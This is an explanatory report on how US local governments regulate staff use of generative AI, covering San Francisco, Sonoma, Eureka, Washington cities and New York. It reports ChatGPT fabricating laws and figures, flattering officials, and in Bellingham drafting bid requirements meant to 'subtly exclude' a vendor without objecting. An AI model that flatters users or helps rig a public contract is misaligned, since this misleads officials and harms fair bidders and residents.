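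The city's own statements support Preston on the main point, though they give no count of departments. The city labeled its *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, published four days before the deadline, "preliminary" and promised a comprehensive version by January 2026. The label and the expired promise were still there after the city modified the dataset on 6 August 2026. That alone could be an oversight. But in March 2026, on the city's *Responsible Use of AI in City Government*, officials still described themselves as "working with city departments" on the inventory and linked to a "preliminary list". So two months after the deadline, the city was not presenting the inventory as complete. More departments may have reported since Preston counted.

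A department may be missing from the inventory because it has no AI that it must list. This may be true of a small office, and the one example the ordinance gives for the Department of Technology, software that detects network intrusions, is exempt. However, Chapter 22J requires each department to "complete and return the Inventory", which seems to mean that even an office with nothing to declare should say so. Without those returns, outsiders cannot tell an office that has no AI from one that ignored the request.

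The ordinance says that department heads "shall" report, and the city's description of the dataset calls the submission a requirement. Preston was therefore wrong about the law when he called compliance "voluntary, at least for now", after quoting the chief information officer's remark that there is "no gavel to bang on the table". He has a point in practice, though, because the chief information officer must collect the answers but can't punish a department that sends none. The officer can't readily use purchasing to force compliance either, because the Mayor's Office had turned down a grand jury proposal to let him reject technology purchases that conflict with city policy.

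The city does not appear to have answered Preston directly. In its April 2026 technology plan, the nearest thing to a reply, the City and County of San Francisco credited its emerging technologies staff with advancing transparency by "implementing" the ordinance. The plan gives no number of departments or systems. New York City has a similar gap. State auditors found in 2026 that it still had no complete inventory of its AI tools (City & State, 2026).

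### Complaints, hearings and the Controller's letter

Anyone who believes a department has left an AI technology out of the inventory can send a written notice to the chief information officer. The department then has 30 days to correct the omission. If it does not, and the chief information officer considers the complaint valid, the officer must include the complaint in a quarterly report to the Board of Supervisors, which must schedule a hearing within 60 days. At the hearing, the department head must explain how the department will comply. The board set no fine, and residents can't sue for damages over a breach.

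A public hearing can embarrass a department head into acting, but the process starts with someone who knows about a tool missing from the inventory, most likely a city employee. The ordinance still allows employees to use the Controller's whistleblower program instead.

Every year, whether or not anyone complains, the Controller, the city's chief financial officer and auditor, must review all departments' inventory responses and confirm in a letter to the supervisors whether each has complied with the reporting rules. The letter would show whether Preston's count is right, because it would have to name every department that had not reported. No letter appears to be public yet. The ordinance sets no date for the first one, and the full inventory was due only in January 2026, so the Controller may not be late.

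The ordinance requires the Controller to check whether departments filed their answers, but not whether a vendor's accuracy figure is true, whether staff fact-checked their drafts or whether residents received their notices. He could choose to look further, since his auditors already examine the city's use of surveillance technology, as in the San Francisco Controller's Office's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025).

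The ordinance that grew out of the AI review of the city code changed those surveillance audits from every year to every five years, over the objections of supervisors who wanted to keep them annual. The ordinance probably does not affect the Controller's AI letter. Its long title, as SF Quorum recorded it in June 2026, lists 119 kinds of reporting requirement, and the AI inventory is not among them.

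## Sonoma County and small cities: binding policies and short rules

Sonoma County, home to nearly half a million people north of San Francisco, requires every user to sign its binding AI rules. The elected Board of Supervisors approved the County of Sonoma's *Administrative Policy 9-6 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) on 10 September 2024, as did the boards of the county's water agency, special districts and community development commission. The policy is not an ordinance, but employees who break it may face discipline up to termination.

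The policy binds employees, contractors and anyone else who uses AI on the county's behalf, on or off county premises. Departments may add their own rules only if these are at least as strict as the county's, and they must notify the unions first. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies, so an employee has to ask her supervisor whether her department has added any.

Department heads must make sure that users receive some education and sign an acknowledgement before they use AI. Signers confirm that they have had "the opportunity to read" the policy and will comply with it. Signing doesn't prove that they read it, but they can't easily claim later that nobody told them about the rules. Fort Worth, Texas, had no such signed acknowledgement.

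### What Sonoma's staff must check and disclose

The main verification rule is that "all AI generated content must be reviewed for accuracy". An appendix of do's and don'ts goes further and tells staff to "personally review and edit the entire AI-generated content" before they use or share it. Read literally, this bars staff from sending out an unedited ChatGPT draft, even if it is accurate. In San José, by contrast, an employee who leaves a draft unedited may only need to add a citation.

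The county recommends fact-checking with official documents, academic journals, reference books and government websites, but not Wikipedia. As in San José, checking these sources should catch an invented law or statistic. The policy does not instruct employees to compare a summary with the original.

The disclosure rule appears in three versions. The transparency section requires staff to indicate when AI "significantly contributed to a work product", but doesn't define "significantly". The summary calls for transparency whenever staff draft content with AI, and the appendix calls for them to identify AI-generated content. An employee who asks Copilot to tidy up a paragraph might have to disclose it under one version but not another.

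Under Sonoma's unusual human-judgement rule, staff may not use AI for decision-making that "may exclude options from otherwise being considered". The examples include narrowing down job applicants or vendors' proposals and making decisions about health care or benefits. The rule is stricter than requiring a person to make the final decision. If Copilot picks five of a hundred applicants for a manager to interview, she makes the final choice, but Copilot has already excluded the other ninety-five.

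The test also comes close to covering omissions. Suppose a planner asks Copilot to summarize a consultant's report on six possible library sites, and the summary leaves one out. Copilot has excluded an option, although nobody asked it to choose. But the policy lists summaries among the common uses of AI, and most employees would probably see this as a summary rather than part of a decision.

Staff also may not use AI to get legal or other advice that requires a professional license, or to create work that requires one, such as legal or engineering documents. The county has since relaxed this rule in its list of approved tools, which lets departments with licensed attorneys use ChatGPT Business for legal research, analysis and drafting if they validate the output, including any case references. The county could argue that the attorney, rather than ChatGPT, creates the legal work. But an attorney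 who had read only the policy she signed would think the county forbids this use of ChatGPT.

### How a tool gets on the list

Before a department introduces an AI tool, the county's information security officer must complete a security review, and County Counsel, the county's legal office, must read the contract or terms of use. The reviewers also ask what data the tool will access, whether the vendor will train its models on county data, and whether the use would break any law. The policy doesn't require them to test how often the tool is wrong, so staff learn from an approval which data they may enter but get very little evidence that the output is reliable.

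The County of Sonoma's public *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations & Restrictions* listed 27 approved products in its 7 April 2026 version, including five versions of ChatGPT. Claude, Gemini and Apple Intelligence were still under review. Unlike San Francisco's inventory, the list mainly shows what staff may use, so an approved product may not be in use.

Seven entries are off limits. The county rejected ChatGPT Enterprise because of its price, although it meets the county's security standards. It rejected AI glasses because they might record confidential information. It bars chatbots that answer the public because their responses "can be inaccurate or misleading". This is the only one of the seven refusals based on accuracy, and the distinction is reasonable because an employee can check a chatbot's answer before a resident sees it, while nobody checks the answers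 of a chatbot on the county's website before residents read them.

Even to use an approved tool, an employee needs her department head's permission and must follow the limits on what data she can enter into each product. She may enter only public information into the free version of ChatGPT, and she must opt out of letting OpenAI train on it. She may enter confidential information, except criminal justice records, into Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, but only if a green shield appears in the corner of the screen. This last rule is good for a busy office because she can check for the shield in a second.

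The list's checking rule is much more demanding. A "qualified individual with appropriate subject matter expertise" must validate all output for accuracy, bias and appropriateness before anyone uses it. The County of Sonoma cites Policy 9-6 as the source of this rule, but the policy only recommends consulting an expert. The stricter rule may well catch more errors, but staff didn't sign it. Those who know only the policy may think that any careful reader can do the check.

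The county repeats this sentence for nearly every product, even where it makes little sense. For example, the county approved Timekettle earbuds, which translate conversations as people speak. A clerk who wears them because she doesn't know Spanish can't have an expert validate each sentence before she hears it. The county bars the earbuds from "official County communications" but doesn't explain whether a conversation at the permit counter is official.

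The list also advises ChatGPT users to delete their chat history once they no longer need it. Deleting chats protects confidential data, but it fits poorly with the policy, which tells staff to treat prompts and outputs as if California's Public Records Act covers them. As in San Francisco, the chat used to write a faulty letter may be deleted before anyone requests it.

### Santa Cruz and Deschutes counties

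Sonoma's policy states that the use of AI "must be limited", but other counties were more welcoming. A year earlier, in September 2023, the supervisors of Santa Cruz County, on the California coast, unanimously adopted a policy that "allows and encourages" staff to keep using AI, according to Local News Matters' *An intelligent decision* (2023). Like Sonoma, Santa Cruz wants human judgement to remain central, but only in "core decisions" about local government operations, while Sonoma's ban on excluding options could apply even to a minor purchase.

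The difference in tone may matter less than it seems, because Sonoma now approves Copilot Chat for confidential data and for a broad range of work, including coding and report writing. Employees may find the county's 2026 list much less discouraging than its 2024 policy.

Deschutes County, in central Oregon, had trouble keeping its rules up to date. In August 2024 it introduced a policy that allowed staff to use approved outside tools. By the following April it had acquired a chatbot called GovAI (judging by its description, unrelated to San José's coalition), and a government version of Copilot had become available. *Approval of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Updates* (2025) explains that staff therefore had to ask for approval of a revised policy. Sonoma can apparently avoid this by updating its list without another vote of its boards, though the legal research exception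 shows how the list can stop matching the policy.

### Deadwood, Eureka and Augusta

Small cities often have much shorter rules. Deadwood, South Dakota, has a one-paragraph clause, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*. Eureka, California, has a policy of a few pages. Augusta, Georgia, a much larger city with its own chief information officer, also has a policy of a few pages, *Use of Generative AI*.

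| | Checking | Disclosure | Approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadwood | Staff are responsible for "verifying the accuracy and appropriateness" of all content | None | "Prior authorization from their supervisor" | Adoption unconfirmed |
| Eureka | "Review, revise, test, and fact-check all output" | When AI "significantly contributed" | Department directors decide which positions may use AI | Adopted, April 2026 |
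| Augusta | An employee must review and verify all content | "Best practice" | IT department approves each tool | Draft, May 2026 |

Deadwood's clause covers the basics in six sentences. It bars employees from putting confidential data into unapproved tools, makes them responsible for checking the output, and bans automating employment decisions "without human oversight". But it doesn't specify whether a supervisor must approve each task, each tool or just the employee, so one verbal approval could satisfy it. It also has no disclosure rule, so the city doesn't have to tell residents when ChatGPT wrote a letter they receive.

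Deadwood may never have adopted the clause. The Deadwood City Commission's *Regular Meeting, November 3, 2025* (2025) records no vote on it. The minutes also indicate the city's size. October's payroll was about $324,000, with separate lines for the trolley, parking ramp and library, but none for IT.

Augusta's draft has the strictest rule on unedited output. Staff may use AI to support or edit their work but not as "the sole author of official documents", and "core content must originate from employees". An employee could ask Copilot to improve her report on road repairs, but she couldn't have it write the report and then check the facts herself. This might prevent some omissions, because someone who wrote the main points is more likely to notice if one disappears. The rule is unclear, though, because the draft also allows staff to generate an outline with AI, and an outline determines much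 of what a document covers.

The draft bars AI from "independently" making decisions in eight areas, including discipline, law enforcement and the order in which emergency services respond. A supervisor could still approve whatever the software recommends. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, citing the tool, its version and the extent of its use. Augusta's IT department followed this recommendation and credited GPT-5 with helping to edit the text.

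Augusta's draft policy also covers penalties in more detail than most. Any breach leads to remedial training, and a major one can lead to suspension of computer access or termination. The only example it gives of a major breach is entering proprietary information into a public chatbot, so sending a resident a letter that cites an invented ordinance might count as minor. The *Public Safety Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed the draft for approval on 12 May 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee or the full commission approved it.

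### How Eureka changed what it copied

Eureka's council approved the first version of its AI policy on 17 March 2026 on the condition that it would revisit the policy in April. Finance Director Lane Millar said the city had largely modeled the policy on Sonoma's, according to Government Technology's *Eureka Revises AI Policy After Debate on Privacy, Jobs and Ethics*. Much of the wording in the two policies is identical.

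The March version made one improvement by defining a "significant" contribution. AI contributes significantly if it supplies original content, a document's structure, or research and analysis, including summaries, but not if it only changes tone, grammar or formatting. This is a better test than San José's, which depends on how the text sounds rather than on what the AI did. A Eureka employee who rewrites every sentence of ChatGPT's draft but keeps its structure must still disclose the use.

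The rule still may not give the council what it wants. *Eureka Council Takes Aim at AI* (Mintz, 2026) reports that in March one member complained that she could hear a "machine voice" in staff reports and emails. But the rule exempts tone, so the emails that bother her may need no disclosure. A ChatGPT analysis must be disclosed even if it is written in plain prose. When another member asked in April how the city would decide what was significant, Millar replied, "There's a lot of discretion there", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Council Roundup*. His example was a strategic plan whose chapters ChatGPT had largely chosen, which suggests that the revised policy still treats structure as significant.

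The main text of the March version copied other parts of Sonoma's policy incompletely. It kept the general rule that a person makes the final decision, but left out Sonoma's test about excluding options and the examples of hiring, contracts and benefits. It also required a "due diligence and compliance review" before staff share confidential data with an AI tool, but left out Sonoma's description of what reviewers must examine.

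The council voted 5-0 on 21 April to adopt a revised policy. It now bars agentic AI, software that completes tasks with little supervision, unless city administrators authorize it. After more than an hour of debate, the council added two amendments, which require written consent before staff upload pictures of people or artists' work and prohibit employees from using AI for work outside their expertise. Councilmember Kati Moulton, who had pressed for the second amendment, said that an employee who can't check whether computer code will do harm, for example, shouldn't have AI write it.

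Moulton's amendment is probably the most useful result of the debate. It resembles San Francisco's requirement that staff know the material they summarize, but a small city may find it easier to apply because a supervisor knows whether an employee is a programmer but can't see whether she checked her code.

### What a small government can enforce

In March, Millar told the council that its restrictions "might look good on paper" but that the city had little ability to monitor staff. He added that programs the city already owned had AI built in. One could read an email, open an attached invoice and prepare it for payment. An employee using that program might not think of herself as using AI, so a rule that applies only when she decides to open ChatGPT would not cover that use.

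Larger governments can monitor employees more closely. Lexington, Kentucky, restricts its staff to Copilot, and an official told the council that her office can monitor activity on city-owned devices and accounts, ArcaMax reported. The office would be able to see an employee open ChatGPT on a work laptop, but not on a personal phone, and it couldn't tell whether anyone had checked Copilot's answers.

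Small governments can copy a policy's text from the GovAI Coalition's templates or from other governments, but a city that copies Sonoma's policy doesn't get Sonoma's security officer or lawyers. Cortez, Colorado, based its eight-page policy on those of Boulder County, San José, Boston, Seattle and Washington State, according to The Journal's *City of Cortez adopts AI policy*. North Pole, Alaska, adopted its policy by council resolution on 20 April 2026, and the City of Homer soon attached it to its *Memo CC-26-97 AI Policy Directive* (2026). Belvedere, California, passed its rules in May on the consent calendar, where a council approves routine items together, according to Callister's *Local agencies move to set rules as AI use expands*.

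Training is also hard to supply. Eureka's city clerk said the policy was vague about training because the city's insurance pool was still developing courses, so department directors would have to manage for now. Sharing courses through an insurer makes sense for cities that can't write their own. A small city can still have a long policy. Dripping Springs, Texas, which has an IT director, has a 21-page document, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary*, that lists five permitted chatbots and requires yearly training for both officials and employees.

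A city like Deadwood can realistically enforce rules if it can check compliance without special software. It can keep a list of who has permission to use AI, with a signed form for each person. It can forbid AI in hiring and ask the people in charge of hiring whether they used it. It can probably enforce a disclosure rule for AI-generated pictures, which are often easy to recognize. Minutes after Eureka's vote, a city employee gave a presentation with several AI-generated images and a disclaimer about AI.

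When employees check AI output, they leave no record of it unless someone asks for one. Cortez tells employees to keep records of the prompts they use for work, which would at least let a supervisor see what they had asked for. An easier method would be for the supervisor to pick one AI-assisted document a month, ask for the source of each figure, and compare any summary with the original. That might take an hour and needs no AI office. Deadwood's clause, Augusta's draft and the March version of Eureka's policy don't call for this kind of review, so these cities will mostly learn that an employee skipped the check when a resident or council member finds the mistake.

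## Washington State: the labelling rule and the chat logs of Everett and Bellingham

Journalists have read thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from city employees in Washington State. They found that staff had corrected many of the chatbot's mistakes, but they found no document labelled as written with ChatGPT's help. The state government had recommended such labels in 2023.

### The state's label and the 2025 policy

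WaTech, the state's technology agency, issued interim guidelines on generative AI in August 2023. *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) reports that the guidelines call for people to review all AI content for bias and accuracy and to keep confidential data out of chatbots. They also advise against using AI to draft messages on "sensitive topics that require a human touch".

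The guidelines call for all AI-generated content used in government business to be labelled with the model, the exact wording of the prompt and the name of the person who reviewed the output. Boston's old footer gave only the model and version, and San Francisco's notice attributes the review to "City staff". The prompt is the most useful addition, because it shows whether the employee asked ChatGPT to fix the grammar or to write the whole letter. It is also the hardest part to supply, because an employee may have sent twenty prompts or pasted a resident's private email into one of them.

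In December 2025 the state adopted a binding policy that doesn't require labels on AI-written text. WaTech's *December 2025 Privacy Points* (2025) calls it Washington's first AI policy and reports that the state's Technology Services Board passed it unanimously, after a year of drafting, agency feedback and union bargaining. WaTech's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) focuses on accuracy and training. New employees must take basic AI training within 60 days, and everyone must repeat it each year. The course must cover automation bias, which Boston's policy doesn't mention by name. Agencies must also monitor the outputs of high-risk generative systems, such as those used in health care or policing, for errors and bias at least once a year.

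The policy is less clear about routine checking. It says that staff "should" fact-check AI content used in public communication or decision-making, and in the next sentence that agencies "must verify" the content they generate. An employee who reads only the first sentence could conclude that an internal memo needs no check.

The 2023 guidance on labelling probably still stands as advice. The new policy states that it replaces nothing, and it links to the old guidelines. But neither document binds cities. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a guide from a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments, says that the policy applies to state agencies and that the guidelines "can be useful" to others. A clerk in Bellingham who leaves off the label therefore breaks no state rule. From February 2027, a new state law will require government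 agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with certain AI systems. That may cover a chatbot on a city's website, but probably not an email that a clerk drafted with ChatGPT and then personally sent.

### Seattle's rules

The City of Seattle's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* has been binding since November 2023. It requires a person to review AI output before each official use. Departments must document their review process, show how they carried out the review and keep the records. San José doesn't ask for a record, even when several people have to review a document. It isn't clear whether Seattle's policy requires one written procedure per department or a note for every email, but either would leave a record that an auditor could review.

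Staff must credit the AI system for every image and video, and for text they use "substantively" in a final product. Each department decides what "substantively" means. The credit names the tool and the department that reviewed the content. It doesn't name the reviewer or include the prompt, so it is easier to write but less informative than the state's label.

Seattle issued a second version of the policy in September 2025 that also covers other kinds of AI. It seems to keep the main duties, since Sanford (2026), in *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption*, described a policy that still required attribution for substantial AI text and a human check on all output. Seattle IT, the city's technology department, criticized the first version as "compliance-centric" in its *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026). Chat logs that Sanford obtained show that some Seattle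 employees used ChatGPT, which the city had not authorized, for emails, presentations and grant applications.

Seattle tested Microsoft's Copilot Chat with 500 employees in late 2025. The 185 who answered a survey reported saving an average of two and a half hours a week. Like San José's figure, this measures time, not errors. Katie Wilson, who became mayor in January 2026, paused the citywide rollout that her predecessor had planned for February, then approved it in May. Andrews (2026) reports in *Seattle approves Copilot for city staff* that the city will also block generally available AI tools that it has not fully reviewed. In her public letter (City of Seattle, 2026), Wilson argued that ignoring the tools would not stop people from using them or help the city comply with its privacy, transparency and records rules. Garces made much the same argument in Boston in 2023.

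### The requests for chat logs

Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen Washington cities. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) and its companion article concentrate on Everett and Bellingham because those cities answered fastest and most fully. Seattle was still sending its records in installments. The logs came from nearly every department in the two cities, and some went back to 2023. Sanford compared them with the letters, emails and plans that the cities sent or published.

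This comparison makes the investigation much better evidence than a survey, in which employees describe their own habits. But the investigation can't show how common any practice is. Two cities that keep and release records promptly may differ from the rest, and Sanford chose striking examples from thousands of pages without counting how many documents contained AI text or errors. The requests covered only ChatGPT, so they would have missed work done with other chatbots.

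The logs were also incomplete. Several end with an employee asking ChatGPT how to export a chat history, which suggests that the cities relied on staff to hand over their own records. The logs included no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said she had used ChatGPT without logging in, so it had saved nothing. She considered that work "transitory", which would mean the city did not need to keep records of it, and said she now logs in. According to MRSC's guide, how long a government must keep saved chats depends on their content and function.

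Stanford University researchers plan to file hundreds of similar requests and build a repository of government chat logs, according to Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*. The repository may provide a broader sample.

### Letters without labels

None of the records Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI. One was a letter in which Lund urged the state to fund a crime victims coordinator for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe near Bellingham. Her assistant gave ChatGPT the state's request for proposals and asked it to write the letter and include some facts about violence in Native communities. About half the sentences in the final version matched ChatGPT's wording in full or in part. Bellingham had no formal AI policy, but a state agency that followed the 2023 guidelines would have labelled such a letter and might have decided that the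 subject needed a human writer.

Everett had its own rule. In mid-2024 (June in one of Sanford's articles, July in the other), its IT department told staff to label AI material "released to external audiences for the purpose of public policy decision making". The following spring, Mayor Cassie Franklin sent US Representative Rick Larsen a letter asking him to co-sponsor a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. ChatGPT had written the entire letter from a three-sentence prompt, and the letter didn't mention this.

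The letter is a clear case for Everett's labelling rule, since it went to a reader outside the city, concerned legislation and was written entirely by the chatbot. Franklin couldn't remember whether her staff had told her they used AI to write it, though she said she was comfortable with their use of AI. Without a label, both Franklin, who signed the letter, and its recipient may have been unaware that AI wrote it.

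An Everett employee used ChatGPT to complete large parts of an application for $7 million in federal housing money and to draft more than 20 letters of support for it. The final application contained 23 letters from different officials and organizations, almost all identical to ChatGPT's drafts. It is unclear whether a grant decision counts as "public policy decision making", but a federal reviewer would have had no reason to suspect that most of the wording came from one employee and a chatbot.

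Everett's rule would probably not cover ordinary replies to residents, which Lund described as a common use of AI in Bellingham. After heavy snow in February 2025, a resident named Bre Garcia complained to the city that nobody had plowed her street, a main road. A communications official pasted her email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that acknowledged her concerns but told her that crews had been out. The official added four words to the reply and sent it. Garcia found it a little dismissive, as if nobody had read her email. When reporters showed her the log, she said it made her wonder whether anyone had seriously thought about her complaint.

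### Invented laws and 29 misread comments

Employees did better at checking ChatGPT's output. Sanford found numerous errors that the chatbot had introduced into drafts of official documents, and staff had corrected most of them. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport when a planner was updating the city's long-term development plan. It cited a nonexistent state law in a social media policy for an Everett police analyst. When an Everett finance official asked about accounting for pollution cleanup costs, it referred to a document that doesn't exist, and the official complained to the chatbot about the false quotation.

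The chat logs may overstate the share of errors that employees caught, because caught errors are easier to find in them. An employee who notices an invented law often tells the chatbot, and that complaint stays in the log. If the employee doesn't notice, a reporter would find the error only by checking the final document against other sources.

Everett's development plan is stronger evidence because Sanford could examine the published version. An employee asked ChatGPT to help analyze housing costs by racial group and told it that factual accuracy was the top priority, but it repeatedly got the percentages wrong. The employee noticed the mistakes and told it not to hallucinate. Although the city council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, the published plan doesn't appear to contain factual errors. Franklin attributed this to the number of people who review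 such a document. That explanation is plausible for a plan that many people read before the council votes, but much less so for an email about snow.

ChatGPT also misrepresented public comments on a draft of the plan, a mistake that a search for false facts would not have caught. An Everett employee had asked it to identify the comments' main themes. It put 29 comments in a "high growth" category and reported that they revealed "significant concerns among respondents about the rapid pace of development". The employee reviewed the 29 comments and found that their overall tone was supportive of more housing and higher density.

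The employee asked whether the analysis was correct and explained what the comments seemed to say. ChatGPT thanked the employee and promised an updated analysis that would represent the comments more accurately.

The employee found the error by reading the 29 comments, as Garces advised in Boston. If there had been 2,900, few employees would have read them all, and a council could easily have received a summary that reversed its residents' views.

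ChatGPT's quick concession isn't reassuring either, because a sycophantic model might have agreed just as politely if the employee had been wrong. The same logs contain a good deal of flattery. ChatGPT called government reports and policies "excellent" and "highly professional", and when an employee asked how a proposed zoning policy would affect a low-income neighborhood in Everett, it praised the policy as "thoughtfully designed". Jai Jaisimha, whose Transparency Coalition campaigns for AI regulation, told Sanford that such flattery, combined with invented facts, could lead officials to find what they expected in large batches of comments. Rereading the comments gives an employee much better evidence of an error than the chatbot's agreement does.

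### Confidential data

Some employees also put confidential information into ChatGPT. A Bellingham IT employee pasted in the city's computer code for tracking homeless encampments and asked for help debugging it. A Bellingham detective's chats contained details of an open case, and some Everett police logs included performance reviews. Records officers redacted these passages before releasing the logs, but the employees had already sent the information to OpenAI. Many other logs contained sensitive personal information that didn't meet the legal test for redaction.

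Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, told Sanford that the city's training clearly forbids entering confidential information and that the city was learning how to explain its expectations better. Everett paid for standard ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees, while others used the free version.

### The billing software contract

In the most serious case in the logs, the chatbot made no mistake. In January 2025 Bellingham assigned an employee to replace its old utility billing software. After five companies gave demonstrations, the employee told a colleague that staff strongly preferred VertexOne, a Houston company, to the other leading candidate, Origin SmartCity. According to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract*, the employee thought a competitive bid would mean "jumping through hoops" and asked whether Bellingham could use the city of Kent's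 contract instead, but the purchasing manager refused.

The employee then began using ChatGPT to write the bid documents, including a long checklist of requirements for bidders to fill in. The employee asked for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City", and ChatGPT suggested five and explained why each would help VertexOne. Two went into the final checklist word for word. One called for fully managed, cloud-based services, and the other for a long-term support plan and at least ten years of financial viability.

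ChatGPT's output had also mentioned that Origin built part of its product on another company's software. The employee asked for a requirement against this, then told ChatGPT to tailor it to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT generated a version that, in the words of its reply, "subtly excludes" the company, and the city used that wording too. Its replies contained no objection to the request. At least 16 of the checklist's 350 requirements matched ChatGPT's output exactly.

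The city accepted bids for 13 days, the legal minimum, and received 13 bids. The employee sat on the selection committee, whose members all gave VertexOne a perfect score in every category except cost. VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its bid was about $2.5 million over five years and Origin's was $1.45 million. Lund approved the $2.7 million contract in June 2025.

ChatGPT's wording may not have changed the result. Staff preferred VertexOne before anyone wrote the requirements, and the hidden requirement didn't eliminate Origin, which finished second. The records contained no sign that the employee stood to gain financially. But a public bid is supposed to give every company a fair chance. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud, called the chats a "major red flag" but declined to draw a legal conclusion without all the facts.

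Bellingham hired an independent investigator after the reporters asked about the chats in December 2025. Lund said the early findings suggested "more context" and that using AI to get around purchasing rules was unacceptable whatever the investigation found. The city expected the investigation to finish in early 2026, but no outcome appears to be public.

The usual duties would have done little to prevent this. The employee could have checked every requirement and found it accurate, and people made the final decision. An ordinary label would have told bidders that ChatGPT had helped with the checklist, but not why. The state's label would have revealed the employee's preference because it includes the prompt, but an employee trying to hide a preference would be unlikely to attach one. Hamilton said such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower. In Bellingham, the public records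 law exposed the plan because the employee had explained it to a chatbot that kept a log.

### The case against labels

Burdick argued against labelling, telling Sanford that employees who review and evaluate a chatbot's output before sending it take responsibility for the content and so don't need to disclose where it came from. This is persuasive where accuracy is concerned. The city is responsible for a wrong date in a letter whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and a label shouldn't excuse the mistake.

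But residents may want to know more than who is responsible. Garcia wanted to know whether someone had considered her complaint, and she would have learned more about that from the prompt than from the employee's willingness to take responsibility for the reply. Burdick's argument also assumes that the review takes place.

Lund told Sanford that Bellingham had discussed labels, but that she didn't think they would ultimately be necessary because AI was becoming so common. She reads AI drafts "top to bottom" and changes a word or two to keep them in her voice, so she feels that the words are hers. The city could avoid needless labels by requiring them only on documents that AI mostly wrote, but this would still include drafts in which Lund changes a word or two.

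Staff would still need to know which uses of AI require a label. Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, distinguished text that a chatbot produces "out of thin air" from text that it bases on existing documents or that people substantially change. The letter to Larsen is plainly in the first group. The letter for the Lummi Nation is harder to classify, because ChatGPT worked from the state's request for proposals and about half of the final sentences didn't match its output. Melissa Morin, Bellingham's communications director, saw no need to disclose using AI to make technical language easier to read. She was much less comfortable with unlabelled images, because staff don't check or rework them as they do text.

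Franklin agreed that people "would want to know" when their government uses AI, though her own letter hadn't told them. Both mayors pointed out that residents use AI to write to the city, and Lund said they sometimes forget to remove the prompt. But residents, unlike officials, don't write on behalf of a government. Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, who studies the ethics of AI in government at the University of Washington, worried that AI-written public messages would damage trust that is already low. Her concern is partly with the use of AI itself, and it would take experiments to find out whether a label would repair trust or damage it further.

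### The cities' new policies

When the investigation appeared in August 2025, both cities were finishing formal policies. Everett's was in final review, and the city expected Franklin to approve it within weeks. The draft followed a GovAI Coalition template and recommended citing AI whenever staff used it for "more than mere language refinement". This covers more documents than the 2024 guidance because it isn't limited to public policy or outside readers. It would clearly apply to the drone letter. But the draft still only recommends citation, and staff hadn't consistently followed the earlier recommendation.

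The draft also moved Everett's staff to Copilot and allowed ChatGPT only by special exemption. The IT director, Chris Fadden, told Sanford that Microsoft's government version had stronger safeguards. But Copilot's chatbot used an OpenAI model too, and Microsoft recommended against using it for high-stakes legal or regulatory questions.

Bellingham planned to adopt its policy by the end of 2025. Burdick preferred a "permissive approach" that encouraged Copilot but let staff use other chatbots, because the industry was changing too fast for tight control to be productive. The city had not decided whether to require citations. Officials in both cities agreed that AI should not screen job applicants or make decisions entirely by itself.

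A Bellingham IT employee had also asked ChatGPT for an example of a city AI policy, and seven of the ten guiding principles in the city's draft procedure appeared to copy parts of its output, mainly replacing "AI system" with "solution". Burdick said staff had vetted the text and that this was how he wanted them to use the tools. Governments often copy each other's AI policies, as Eureka did with Sonoma's, but they can at least ask the other government how its rules worked. According to Cascade PBS, reporters in Chattanooga, Tennessee, later found that their city's policy was also written partly with AI.

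Snohomish County, which includes Everett, chose a slower method. After the stories appeared, its council decided the county needed an AI policy and began assembling about 40 residents to study other governments' rules and write the policy.

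## New York: staff guidance, a public chatbot and what auditors found

In Everett and Bellingham, an employee could correct ChatGPT's mistakes before a resident saw them. In September 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that answered business owners' questions without anyone checking each answer, and some of its advice would have led them to break the law. Six months later, the city issued guidance for its staff. Auditors have since examined the chatbot and the city's oversight of AI, but they have learned much less about how employees use AI.

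### What staff should do and what they must do

New York's first guidance, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Preliminary Use Guidance* (2024), took effect on 5 March 2024. Most of its instructions are for the agencies that the office, the city's central technology agency, works with, rather than for individual employees. Under the guidance, agencies should have staff review any AI content before anyone shares it or treats it as final. They should also check the content independently, using trusted publications and websites or a subject expert, and verify that citations are real and correctly used. They should always label AI content, even if staff have edited it.

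This labelling instruction covers many more documents than San José's, where an edited draft usually needs no citation. But the office called disclosure "best practice" and used "should" for all these instructions, so a clerk who leaves the label off a letter has not clearly broken a rule.

On 30 December 2025 the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation replaced this document with a longer one, *NYC Use Guidance*. Most of its instructions appear under the heading "What you should do". Only the cybersecurity chapter has a "What you must do" heading, though a few other duties come from existing laws.

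| Subject | March 2024 | December 2025 | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking output | Staff review everything before sharing it | A process for validating output, with expert review "where relevant" | Advice |
| Citations | Check that they are valid and correctly used | Check that the source exists and supports the claim | Advice |
| Disclosure | Label all AI content, even after editing | Disclose when AI generated or assisted with content | Advice |
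| Accounts | Use tools only with the agency's approval | Use only approved accounts that the city manages | Duty |
| Personal data | Consult the agency's privacy officer | Comply with privacy laws and policies | Duty |
| List of tools | Report tools that Local Law 35 covers | Report tools that Local Law 35 covers | Duty |

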